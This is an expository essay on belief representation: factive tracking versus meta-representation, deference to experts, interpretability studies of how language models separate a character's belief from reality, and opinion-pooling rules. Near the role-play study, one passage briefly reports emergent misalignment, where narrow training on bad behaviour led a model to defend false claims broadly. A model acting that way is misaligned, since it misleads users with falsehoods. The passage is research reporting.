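Every row of an access table guides the agent's own choices in some situation. An agent also has to keep track of other agents' beliefs, which it doesn't itself act on. Suppose the council settles on model A while the town across the river works from model B. To predict what the town will build, the council should calculate with B. A town that gives a low river a probability of 0.1 will move its low quarter. When the council returns to planning its own levee, it should use 0.9 again. It may later decide, as a separate step, that the town's opinion is evidence about the river, but storing the 0.1 should not by itself change the council's estimate.

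### Copies, files and tags

In 1987 the psychologist Alan Leslie asked how a two-year-old can pretend that a banana is a telephone without becoming confused about what telephones are. He proposed a mechanism called decoupling, in which the child's mind copies an ordinary representation and puts the copy in something like quotation marks, attached to a person and an attitude, as in "Mother pretends of this banana that it is a telephone." The child does not use the quoted part when reasoning about real bananas. Leslie thought that the same mechanism lets people represent beliefs, so that someone can represent "Alice thinks the fruit is an orange" without concluding that the fruit is an orange.

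The philosopher François Recanati describes the mind as keeping a file on each object it thinks about, and a further file, indexed to another person, for that person's view of the object. The psychologist Josef Perner and his colleagues applied this account to children. Suppose Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. A child who understands the situation has one file for the ball as it is, in the box, and another for the ball as Sally takes it to be, in the basket. The child also needs a link between the two files that marks them as being about the same ball. Without it, the child would know that Sally has a belief about some ball, but not that she is wrong about this one.

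Decoupled representations and indexed files are both forms of meta-representation, since they store the content of someone else's belief. *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources* (Quillien and Taylor-Davies, 2026) compares meta-representation with a less demanding format, factive tracking. If Bob and Alice can both see an apple on a table, Bob can store "there is an apple on the table" once, in his own world-model, and add a tag to show that Alice knows it too. Because the tag can only be present or absent, it cannot record that Alice thinks the fruit is an orange.

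Suppose Bob's world-model contains 1,000 independent facts, each with eight equally likely values, so each fact takes three bits to store. A full copy of Alice's model would take 3,000 bits, as much as Bob's own. Tagging each fact with whether Alice knows it takes at most 1,000 bits, and an efficient code needs about 290 if she knows 95% of the facts.

Bob could also store individual beliefs as Alice's and assume that she agrees with him about everything else. Each entry then needs about ten bits to identify the fact and three for the value Alice gives it.

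| Format | What Bob stores about Alice | Cost | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | Her value for every fact | 3,000 bits | All of them |
| Meta-representation of single beliefs | Her value where it differs from his | About 13 bits per belief | Those on the list |
| Factive tracking | Whether she knows each fact | At most 1,000 bits | None |

The list of differences takes less space than 1,000 one-bit tags if Alice disagrees with Bob about at most 76 facts, and less than a full copy if she disagrees about at most 230. Both the list and the tags save space only by reusing Bob's own model for whatever he and Alice have in common.

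The council can use tags for most of what its neighbour knows, such as where the bridges are and what stone costs. Tags fail on the one point where the towns' models conflict. The council could tag its neighbour as not knowing that the chance of a low river is 0.9, but it can't predict that the neighbour will move houses without representing the neighbour's own estimate of 0.1. Factive tracking can therefore handle only what rival world-models share, and an agent needs meta-representation for the points where they conflict.

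### When a tag is enough

Quillien and Taylor-Davies ask which format an observer should use when it can process only limited information. They answer with a mathematical model and simulated observers, and compare the results with other researchers' experiments on children and primates.

The task is a version of the story about Sally and the ball. Someone hides an item in box B, chosen at random from N closed boxes. An actor sees this happen with probability Pr(A). With probability Pr(D), the item then moves to a randomly chosen box, which may be B again, while the actor isn't looking. The item ends up in box S. The actor then chooses a box, Y, to search. An actor who saw the item being hidden chooses B, apart from occasional mistakes, and one who didn't chooses at random. The observer has seen everything and has to predict Y.

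The observer already knows S, because it may want the item for itself, and the model lets it reuse this knowledge for free. Everything else that matters is in X, which consists of whether the actor saw the hiding (A), whether the move took place (D) and the original box (B). From X the observer forms a compressed representation, Z. The best way of forming Z is the one that solves this problem:

maximise I(Y; Z | S) subject to I(X; Z) ≤ C

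Here, I stands for mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first expression measures how much Z helps an observer that already knows where the item is to predict the actor's choice. The second measures how much information about the scene Z preserves, and C is the observer's capacity. Quillien and Taylor-Davies assume that evolution, development or learning has roughly solved this problem for the observer, which follows the resulting policy. They count a policy as factive if Z contains little or no information about B, the content of the actor's belief, and relatively more about A and D, which determine whether the actor knows where the item is.

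The main example has three boxes, with Pr(A) = 0.2 and Pr(D) = 0.05. Observers with low capacity extract information about A and D but none about B, which appears in Z only above a certain capacity.

If we ignore the actor's mistakes, the actor is ignorant of the item's location in 80% of rounds and knows it in 19%. In the remaining 1%, the actor saw the item being hidden, but it was moved afterwards. A third of those moves put the item back in its original box, so the actor has a false belief in only about one round in 150. The next table compares idealized policies by how much information they store and how much of the possible improvement in prediction they achieve.

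| What the observer records | Average information per round | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0% |
| Whether the actor knows | 0.70 bits | 94% |
| Whether the actor knows, plus the belief's content if the move took place | 0.80 bits | 100% |
| The content of the actor's belief whenever it has one | 1.04 bits | 100% |

An observer that can't use the third policy loses very little by using the second. This result depends on how rare false beliefs are. If the actor saw the hiding in 80% of rounds and the move took place in half of them, the same yes-or-no tag would achieve only about 40% of the possible improvement.

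The simulations follow this pattern. Factive policies are common where unseen moves are rare and the actor sees the hiding rarely or moderately often. They become more common as the number of boxes grows, because storing the content of a belief takes more information when there are more possible beliefs. Factive tracking did not emerge in control simulations that penalized the observer for knowing S, which supports the claim that the saving comes from reusing one's own world-model.

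Observers with high capacity don't always record beliefs in full either. When unseen moves are rare, their policies come close to the third row of the table, treating knowledge as the default and recording content only for false or accidentally true beliefs. They record the content of most beliefs when such moves are frequent. The council could likewise assume that its neighbour shares its information and make a separate entry only where it has reason to think otherwise.

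### The errors that tags predict

Quillien and Taylor-Davies then tested three simulated observers from the main example, with capacities (C) of 0, 0.5 and 1, on four kinds of case. The observer with C = 0 can extract nothing from the scene, so it makes the same prediction in every case.

| Case | Prediction at C = 0.5 | Prediction at C = 1 | Young children and other primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor knows where the item is | The item's box | The item's box, more confidently | Both predict correctly |
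| The actor has a false belief | Almost even between boxes | The box where the actor last saw the item | Both often fail, in different ways |
| The actor is ignorant | Any box | Any box | Both distinguish ignorance from knowledge |
| The actor's belief is true by accident | Almost even between boxes | The item's box | Primates fail, and some studies find the same in children |

In the most revealing case, the actor's belief is true by accident. The actor sees the item go into a box, and someone takes it out and puts it back while the actor is away. Philosophers call these Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who used similar examples to argue that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. An observer that uses tags removes the actor's tag when the item leaves the box. It has no record of what the actor believed, so it can't restore the tag when the item returns, and it treats the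 actor as ignorant even though the actor will go straight to the right box.

The observer with no capacity does better here than the one with C = 0.5. Averaged over all rounds, the actor goes to the item's box about 46% of the time, and the observer with no capacity always bases its prediction on that average. An observer that used the tags perfectly would give that box only 33%.

Chimpanzees and rhesus macaques fail in experiments with this structure but succeed in closely matched cases where the other individual really knows. This pattern is better evidence for factive tracking than failure with false beliefs, which has many possible explanations. An animal that assumed everyone shared its picture of the world would get the accidental case right.

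The simulation fits children less well. Those under four typically predict that Sally will look where the ball really is, whereas the simulated observer with C = 0.5 leans only slightly towards the real location. Quillien and Taylor-Davies accept that this bias is probably too small to explain the children's predictions. The simulation is closer to how primates respond. In one experiment, primates found every outcome of a false-belief scene equally surprising, even when the actor went to a box that had never held the item.

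There is also some evidence that human adults use knowledge as a default. People judge what someone knows at least as fast as they judge what someone believes. If they had to work out the belief first and then check it against the facts, judging knowledge should take longer.

Human infants and non-human primates pass false-belief tasks under some conditions, and researchers dispute what those results mean. The model is compatible with either side, since a creature might be unable to represent beliefs, or might be able to but fall back on tags when a task is demanding. Quillien and Taylor-Davies compared the model with broad patterns that researchers had already found. They chose the probabilities in their example and did not measure how often any animal meets a false belief. They also make a new prediction, that signs of meta-representation will turn up more often in species that can process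 more information, even among close relatives.

### When the other agent knows more

Factive tracking suits an observer who knows whatever the other agent knows. The online essay *Vingean agency* describes the opposite case, in which Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He may not share her goals, but he expects her to pursue them at least as well as he could. The essay is named for the writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself.

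According to the essay, Bob then has little use for a separate record of Alice's beliefs. Suppose Alice wants cheese, and Bob thinks the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. He might expect Alice to be 90% confident in one side but not know which side. His average estimate of her credence in "left" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as his own credence. When she turns left, he can raise his own credence to 0.9. He doesn't need to store "Alice thinks the cheese is on the left" separately, because he now thinks so too.

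A separate record of the other's beliefs becomes useful when Alice and Bob each know something the other doesn't. One commenter points out that this can happen even if Alice is very intelligent, because Bob may have seen evidence that she hasn't. She could not work out some facts about the world without outside information, however intelligent she is.

Another commenter doubts that Bob can do without a separate record of Alice's beliefs, even when she knows more than he does. Suppose Bob is a mediocre physicist and Alice has just invented general relativity. Bob knows she believes that time and space are relative, but he has no idea what this means. To predict how objects will move, he should still use Newton's physics, even where the calculation assumes something that contradicts her belief. The commenter therefore proposes that Bob keep a list of Alice's known beliefs and use it to predict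 what she will do in closely related matters. For everything else, he would use his own world-model to work out what would achieve her goals.

The essay replies that Bob can believe the sentence "time and space are relative" without understanding it. Since Bob trusts Alice, her belief becomes his, and he needs no special rule for predicting her. The essay compares this with watching a car mechanic. Most people believe that mechanics often need wrenches, which helps them predict what a mechanic will do, even though they couldn't repair the car themselves.

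The reply shows that Bob doesn't have to store the sentence as Alice's belief, but it doesn't show him how to calculate with it. Even if he believes that time and space are relative, he still has only Newton's equations to work with, so the commenter is right to distinguish between knowing that Alice believes something and being able to use it. Similarly, a council may fully accept a hydrologist's statement that a river's behaviour is changing but, without a model of the change, still have to set the height of the levee by its old figures.

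In *Meaning & Agency*, Demski (2023) describes endorsing a process as being willing to adopt its conclusions if one knew them. Bob endorses Alice's physics calculations in this sense, but he can't carry them out.

A third commenter removes the contradiction between Bob's belief and his method by having him treat Newton's physics as an approximation once he learns that Alice rejects it. Bob can then use past experience or new experiments to estimate how far wrong it might be. Relativity implies that Newton's equations are false, but they can still be accurate enough for this bridge. This is the best of the replies when Bob can limit the error, but he may not be able to if he doesn't understand the new theory well enough to see where the old one fails.

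The essay then presents a harder case, in which Alice starts writing unfamiliar mathematics on a whiteboard whenever she says something is relative. Bob can't even divide it into equations, so he has no sentence to believe. He can record that the letter beta seems to come up often, but this is a fact about Alice's behaviour, and nothing in his own view of physics would have led him to expect it. The essay's reply grants that Bob seems to need a special model of Alice here, and it ends without a firm conclusion.

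The concession supports much of the commenter's two-part store, though for a slightly different reason from the original one. Bob needs a separate entry when he can't turn what Alice has in mind into a belief of his own. The author also allows Bob to patch a coherent world-model with expert knowledge that doesn't fit it, provided that the whole counts as Bob's beliefs, since a limited agent's beliefs need not form one coherent model. The remaining disagreement is therefore largely about what to call the store. Either way, Bob needs a record of which parts to calculate with and which only help him predict Alice.

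### One's own impression and the belief one would bet on

People who defer to an expert often keep their own model as well. The essay *Models vs beliefs* gives an example from basketball. The analyst Ben Taylor ranks Draymond Green's best years as the 22nd best of any player this century. The essay's author ranks them around 45th using his own model. If an all-knowing judge offered him a million dollars for naming the correct rank, he would answer 22, because he trusts Taylor's model more than his own. He still wants to tell Taylor that the ranking is wrong.

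These attitudes are compatible because his own impression comes from the reasons he can assemble and weigh himself, while his betting belief also depends on how reliable his reasoning is compared with Taylor's. In this case, the world-model he stores without acting on is his own. A commenter mentions a similar observation by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, that one philosopher can disagree with another while accepting that the other is cleverer and better informed.

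Another commenter suspects that the two men mean different things by "best." The author replies that both rank players by roughly how much they improve a team's chances of winning a championship. If they did mean different things, there would be no conflict to resolve, so it's worth checking this before deferring to anyone.

The same commenter asks why someone who thinks a better answer exists wouldn't change his own view to match. The author revises his model when he learns something from Taylor. He imagines starting with only shooting and passing, scoring Green 15 and 90 out of 100, and giving shooting twice the weight, for an overall score of (2 × 15 + 90) / 3 = 40 and a rank of perhaps 500th. Taylor's arguments might then lead him to add defence and give passing more weight, which could lift Green to 325th. But even after many changes, his ranking still differs from Taylor's, and he can't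 tell why. If he just wrote Taylor's 22 into the model, he would lose the evidence that something is missing from it. Another commenter compares this to modelling a quantity that has five components when the model so far includes only three. Such a model may give worse answers than trusting an expert, but building it helps its owner understand how things work.

One commenter suggests adopting another person's answer when your confidence in that person, multiplied by their confidence in their model, exceeds your confidence in your own model. For example, someone who trusts Taylor at 0.8, when Taylor is 0.7 confident, would compare 0.56 with a confidence of 0.3 in their own model and defer. The rule selects one answer and ignores the other, which is reasonable when only an exact answer wins the prize. A guess of 33, roughly halfway between the two rankings, would win only if both were wrong.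 For a probability, such as the chance of a low river, averaging your own view with the expert's often makes more sense.

It also matters whether people tell each other their own impressions or the beliefs they would bet on. *Models vs beliefs* raises the concern that progress would stop if everyone repeated the expert's view. A group can also count the same evidence several times. Suppose five councillors are each 90% confident that model A is right, but only because they all trust the same hydrologist. A colleague who starts from even odds and treats these as five independent judgements will multiply the odds by nine five times and reach 59,049 to one, when the hydrologist's opinion supports only nine to one. If the councillors had reported their own impressions separately from the beliefs they would bet on, their colleague could have seen that there was only one judgement to count.

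## How language models keep a character's belief apart from the facts

Researchers can examine how a trained language model stores another agent's belief, and can change what is stored. A language model is a network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, that token's internal state, and revises the list through a stack of layers. Attention lets the model use the states of earlier tokens when it computes those of later ones. Researchers can use software to record all of these numbers and replace any of them during the calculation.

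A model's answers alone reveal little about how it stores a character's belief. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave models and people stories like the one about Sally and her ball. Every model correctly predicted that the character would look in the old place, but earlier tests had shown that small changes, such as making the containers transparent, could lead models to answer wrongly. Sclar and colleagues later searched for stories that are hard for models. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that accuracy on those stories fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. A model that passes the standard test might therefore be tracking the belief, or it might have learned how such stories usually go.

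### Copying part of a calculation

Researchers use interchange interventions to test what information a part of a model's internal state carries. They run the model on "Anna believes the cup is blue", then on the same sentence with "red". Next, they copy one small slice of internal state from the red run into the blue run, leaving the rest unchanged, and ask the model what Anna thinks. If the answer changes from blue to red, the copied slice carries the colour.

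The slice can be the whole state at one token and layer, or a few directions within it. If it is a few directions, a search program usually chooses them by keeping the model fixed and looking for the directions whose replacement best changes the answer. Copying a random slice of the same size provides a baseline.

### Looking back through a story

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model from Meta. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither character sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what she believes the bottle contains. Its accuracy was 95.7% on these stories and 99% on versions that state who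 can see whom.

They found that the model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind, using what they call ordering identifiers. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second. At the word "coffee", the model stores the identifier "second drink" together with copies of "second character" and "second object", which serve as an address. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies the same two identifiers to the end of the text, where they serve as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves "second drink". A further lookback uses that identifier as a pointer to retrieve the word "coffee" itself.

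The best evidence for this account comes from copying the model's state at the final token from a run on a second story into the run on the original. In the second story, Carla first fills her cup with tea, and then Bob fills his bottle with water. Copying the state after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", as it would if the state already held the word. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which neither run would have given on its own. Tea is the first drink in the second story and beer is the first in the original, so the copied state must have held the drink's position at that stage rather than the word.

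Stories in which one character can see the other need an extra step. The model forms an identifier for the sentence that says who sees whom, and later tokens use it to retrieve information about the observed character. The researchers tested this by replacing the model's internal states for a "cannot see" sentence with those for its "can see" version. Replacing the sentence's states changed the answer only in layers 10 to 23, and replacing the states of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, they had to replace both, as one would expect if a pointer and an address must match. Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers could not establish exactly what information this step retrieves.

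Prakash and colleagues also report the mechanism in two other models and on a separate set of stories. But nobody in the main stories has a false belief. Carla either knows what a container holds or has no idea, so a model could answer every question using factive tracking, which records only whether she knows each fact.

Identifiers based on order also work less well in longer texts. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models lists such as who loves which food. With twenty pairs, order explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle of the list. The models also used the name in the question to find its partner, or followed a direct pointer to the answer. A formula combining all three methods reproduced one model's predictions with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for order alone. These lists don't involve beliefs, but the results make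 it unlikely that a model could follow a large cast of characters by order alone.

### The blue cup and the red cup

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave a model a false belief and the fact: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then had to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They randomized the order of the sentences so that a model could not succeed by repeating the last colour.

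They first looked at the colour word and found a small slice of the model's state there, the value slot, that controls the answer about Anna's belief. Copying the slot moved the answer about reality 89–95% as strongly as the answer about her belief, in models from three families (Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2), so the slot holds a colour without marking whether it belongs to the belief or to reality. In one Qwen model, though, a simple classifier that read the full state at that word, rather than just the slot, could tell perfectly whether the colour came from the belief sentence or the reality sentence.

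The model separates belief from fact at the end of the question, using slices of its internal state that Steele and colleagues call routers. To find them, the researchers took the model's state from another story, in which someone held a belief about a different object in a different colour, and copied a slice of it into a question that would normally get the true answer. The model switched to Anna's belief, blue, in every case and never gave the other story's colour, so the slice had changed which stored value the model read out without bringing in a value of its own. Another slice switched questions about belief to the true colour. Each router produced at most 28% of the other's effect.

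An agent can be told what someone believes or infer it. In one set of stories, the text states what Anna believes. In another, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna, so the model must infer that Carol thinks the cup is blue. In models without instruction training (the extra training that makes a model follow requests), slices trained on one kind of belief also controlled the other, with 0.74 to 0.97 of the effect they had on the kind they were trained on. In an instruction-trained Qwen model, the slice trained on stated beliefs had only 0.47 times as much effect on inferred beliefs as on stated ones.

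Both kinds of belief thus end up in largely the same place, but by different routes. When the researchers changed which painter Carol sees, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about her belief in 99% of cases. Adding a sentence about what someone could see left stated beliefs unchanged in 100% of cases on Qwen and 95% on Mistral.

Three models with 7 billion adjustable numbers (7B) could infer a character's belief from what the character sees, whichever order the colours came in. Three models with about 3 billion (3B) either relied on whichever colour came last or were unreliable. Only Qwen was tested at both sizes, and part of the difference came from how the researchers asked, since a 3B model given four worked examples also solved the task in either order. The same examples didn't help it keep a belief apart from a conflicting fact, and instead led it to answer by the order of the sentences.

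In a preliminary test of beliefs about beliefs, the model is given a text in which Ben thinks the cup is blue and Anna knows it is red, and is asked what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9% without instruction training and 94% with it. A prompt that led the version without instruction training through the question in two steps raised its score to nearly 100%, so that version had the ability but had failed to use it.

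### Whether the slice belongs to the model

A search for a slice with a large effect may find one that the model doesn't normally use. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible search can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm to language models with random weights. Steele and colleagues restrict their searches to straight-line directions, which avoids this extreme case.

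A more specific problem affects straight-line searches too. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that copying a learned slice often changed the answer more than copying the whole state, about three times as much in one small model. This can happen because the rest of the state counteracts the slice's effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they stopped rewarding the search for producing ever larger effects, so it came mainly from the search.

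This problem is less of a concern for the work on lookbacks, because copying whole states gave the same results as copying learned slices. The transfer figures for the value slot are more doubtful, since they compare a slice's effect on one question with its effect on another, rather than with the effect of the whole state. A 95% transfer shows that the slice has about the same effect on both questions, but not how much the model relies on it.

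Steele and colleagues have better evidence for the routers. They removed the router slices from ordinary runs, with nothing copied in. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on Anna's belief and from 100% to 2% on reality. Removing random slices made almost no difference. One control failed on Qwen, where copying in the belief router partly disrupted questions that were already about belief. All of the tests also used only a few sentence templates.

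### Outdated photographs and copied lists

Nothing so far shows that these mechanisms are specific to beliefs. Sahin and colleagues compared false beliefs with photographs and copied lists in the programming language Python, which can also become outdated. A photograph of a food truck still shows it on the old street after the truck has moved. A copied list keeps its old contents when the original changes, but a second name for the original list gives the changed contents.

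In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, largely the same attention heads responded in all three cases when the stored version no longer matched the current one. Heads in later layers then fetched the answer. The researchers measured how the heads' output changes when a photograph goes out of date, and added that change to stories about beliefs. This pushed the model towards the alternative answer slightly more strongly than the change measured on beliefs themselves (23.2 against 20.9 on the model's internal scale). Transfer was weaker elsewhere. On Python programs, the change measured on beliefs had only 36% of the effect of the change measured on the programs themselves.

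Steele, Wen and Han found similar overlap in a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026). A slice trained to control one kind of non-actual setting, such as a hypothetical, also controlled beliefs and the past. In humans, by contrast, one brain region responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Sahin and colleagues found no circuits specific to beliefs in the models, but they don't rule them out.

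Sahin and colleagues could move answers both ways by adding or subtracting a single direction, which doesn't fit neatly with the two separate routers. But they always asked what the character believed and varied whether the belief was out of date, while Steele and colleagues varied whether the question was about belief or reality. A model could use one signal for the first distinction and two for the second. Sahin and colleagues also couldn't distinguish a pointer from a simple bias towards one answer, because each of their stories had only two possible answers.

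### When the user's belief is false

The tests above involve characters in stories. Models have more trouble when a user states a false belief and asks about it. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun et al., 2025) tested 24 models with questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when X was true to 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. In an earlier version, *Belief in the Machine* (2024), models scored 80.7% on tasks about other people's beliefs and 54.4% on tasks about the user's own.

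Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, trace much of the problem to models answering whether a claim is true instead of whether someone believes it. They tested ten newer models with public weights. With wordings such as "I think" and "I believe", accuracy on false claims was 48.3%. Telling the models not to check facts raised it to 80.7%, and telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. The models could therefore often report the belief but tended to correct it instead. Accuracy also depended on the wording, and was 50 points lower for false claims than for true ones after "I vaguely remember", but 14 points higher after "I seriously doubt".

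These errors look more like failures to select the belief than to store it. Similarly, when Steele and colleagues gave their models the neutral prompt "The cup is", the models usually produced the true colour. But Nguyen and Salim didn't test whether routers were involved. When they reduced the models' attention to the claim, accuracy on false claims rose from 59% to 71% in one model, but most others improved little or not at all.

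Longer conversations provide some support for lookbacks, but not for the idea that a simple slice controls what the model writes. In *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025), a classifier could read the user's belief from an 8B model's internal state with 81.7% accuracy after several turns on other topics. When the experimenters blocked attention to the message that had revealed the belief, accuracy fell to 38–40%, close to the one in three expected from guessing, so the model was apparently looking the belief up when needed. Accuracy on whether the claim was true stayed above 80%. Attempts to change the stored belief had no reliable effect on what the model wrote.

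### Reporting a belief, using it and adopting it

An agent usually stores a rival's belief to predict what the rival will do, so the belief has to affect more than a direct answer about it. In their companion paper, Steele and colleagues gave a model a coloured object and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. In every test, one slice changed the colour the model reported but not who received the object. Another always changed the recipient but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. In a second model, though, the slice for the reported colour also changed the recipient about half the time.

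This matters when someone uses such a model to predict another agent. Suppose the council asks the model what the neighbour across the river will build. The model might correctly report that the neighbour assigns a probability of 0.1 to a low river, yet base its prediction on a probability of 0.9. The council would have to check the prediction as well as the report.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model that speaks from someone else's world-model comes to adopt it. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and used a classifier to score how true a statement appears to be from the model's internal state. A score of 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Training the model on 300 answers in character raised the score of false claims from the figure's era by only 0.05. When challenged,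 the model stood by such claims 14% of the time.

A more thorough form of character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model then defended the claims 62% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely. In that case, the score for false claims about historical evils rose by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time. The character-trained model therefore defended its character's beliefs about as often as the misaligned model defended false claims, although its internal score rose less than half as much. The score may partly reflect how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than whether the model treats it as true.

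## Combining the models' credences before choosing

An agent with several models can merge their probabilities before choosing an act. Philosophers and statisticians call the merging step pooling. In *Opinion Pooling* (2024), Elkin and Pettigrew survey the main rules and find that each of the standard ones lacks some desirable property. The two best-known rules give the same forecast for the town's river in a single year, but different forecasts for two years taken together.

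### Linear and geometric pooling

Linear pooling takes a weighted average. With weight w on model A and 1 − w on model B, the pooled credence in an event X is

w × A(X) + (1 − w) × B(X)

Geometric pooling multiplies instead of adding, and it starts from complete outcomes rather than single events. For each outcome ω, it raises each model's probability to the power of that model's weight and multiplies the results:

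c × A(ω)^w × B(ω)^(1 − w)

The constant c makes the pooled probabilities sum to 1. The probability of an event is the sum of the pooled probabilities of the outcomes in which it happens. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* interprets the pooling rule as averaging the experts' evidence, since it averages the logarithms of their odds.

For one year, model A gives a low river 0.9 and model B gives it 0.1, so both rules return 0.5 at equal weights. Over two years, with each model treating the years as independent, the pools look like this:

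| First year, second year | Model A | Model B | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Low, high | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| High, low | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| High, high | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The linear pool still gives a low river a probability of 0.5 in each year, but it gives two low years 0.41 rather than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The years are independent in each model but correlated in the pool, because a low first year is evidence that A is right, and if A is right, another low year is likely.

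Suppose the first year is low. A council that pooled linearly beforehand now gives a second low year a probability of 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. If it updates each model first, the forecasts stay at 0.9 and 0.1, because each model treats the years as independent, and pooling them with the old weights gives 0.5. Geometric pooling gives 0.5 in either order, so it commutes with updating. But it would also give 0.5 after ninety low years out of a hundred, so a council that uses it never learns which model did better.

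### Why no rule has every property

Elkin and Pettigrew set out theorems that explain the pattern. Aczél and Wagner, and separately McConway, proved in the early 1980s that, with more than two possible outcomes, only linear pooling meets two requirements: the pooled credence in an event depends only on the models' credences in that event, and the pool keeps any credence on which all the models agree. Madansky had shown in 1964 when two credence functions can be pooled linearly before or after updating on evidence E with the same resulting credence in X. One function must have all the weight, or the two must agree on the probability of E or on the probability of X given E. The river models meet none of these conditions. A rule that meets both requirements and always commutes with updating must therefore give one model all the weight.

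*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) explains why geometric pooling commutes with updating. Updating multiplies a model's probability for each outcome by L, the probability of the evidence given that outcome, and then rescales. If both models update before they are pooled with weights w and 1 − w, the pooled probability is multiplied by L^w × L^(1 − w), which equals L, the same factor as when the update comes after pooling.

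A drawback of geometric pooling is that the result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two forecasters both give "no rain" a credence of 0.5. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other gives them 1/3 and 1/6. If the outcomes are just "rain" and "no rain", the geometric pool keeps the 0.5 for no rain. If heavy and light rain are separate outcomes, it gives no rain about 0.515, even though both forecasters gave it 0.5. Geometric pooling kept the two years independent in the river table because the two years make up the whole outcome, but Dietrich and List point out that it doesn't preserve independence in general.

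It is disputed whether pooling should commute with updating, so that the order of the two makes no difference. Dietrich and List worry that if the order matters, someone who controls a piece of information can manipulate the group's opinion by choosing when to release it. Elkin and Pettigrew respond with an example in which Daniel and Fang are equally expert and so at first deserve equal weight. Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. Once the newspaper reports that Sugar won, Daniel has the better record, and it would be strange to leave the weights unchanged.

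Howard Raiffa showed in 1968 how much the weights have to move if a linear pool is to give the same result in either order:

new w = w × A(E) / (w × A(E) + (1 − w) × B(E))

This is Bayes' rule for model weights again, and a council that follows it gets 0.82 whether it pools or updates first. The rule also answers the worry about manipulation, since the order matters only to a council that keeps its weights fixed. Where models make forecasts that someone can check, Elkin and Pettigrew have the stronger argument.

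A council might also want to give each model more weight on its specialty, A on low years and B on high ones. Linear pooling does not allow this because, as Dietrich and List explain, it needs the same weights for every event to keep its probabilities coherent. If A gets a weight of 0.8 for the event "low" and B gets 0.8 for "high", each event has a pooled probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the two add up to 1.48.

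### Shared and private information

An average of credences always lies between the lowest and the highest, but sometimes the combined credence should fall outside that range. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% confident in a dosage and an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident in it. Averaging slightly lowers the first doctor's confidence, although learning that the colleague is nearly as confident ought to raise it.

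Dietrich and List trace the difference to information. They recommend geometric pooling when people reason from the same evidence, because a second opinion then adds no new data. When each person has private evidence, they recommend multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the probabilities without first shrinking them by weights. From a neutral starting point, the doctors' odds are about 32 to one and 24 to one. If the doctors relied on separate evidence, multiplying their odds gives 776 to one, or a credence of 0.999. The same rule goes badly wrong on shared evidence, as it did when the colleague used it to turn five councillors' trust in one hydrologist into odds of 59,049 to one.

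In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) give a newer argument for multiplying. In their example, a reader has a credence of 0.4 in a claim and then reads a newspaper columnist who puts it at 0.8. Splitting the difference gives 0.6, and multiplying gives 0.73. They favour multiplying because the order in which the reader sees the columns should not matter. Suppose a second columnist puts the claim at 0.2. A reader who splits the difference each time ends at 0.4 if the 0.8 came first and at 0.55 if it came last. Multiplying gives 0.4 in either order.

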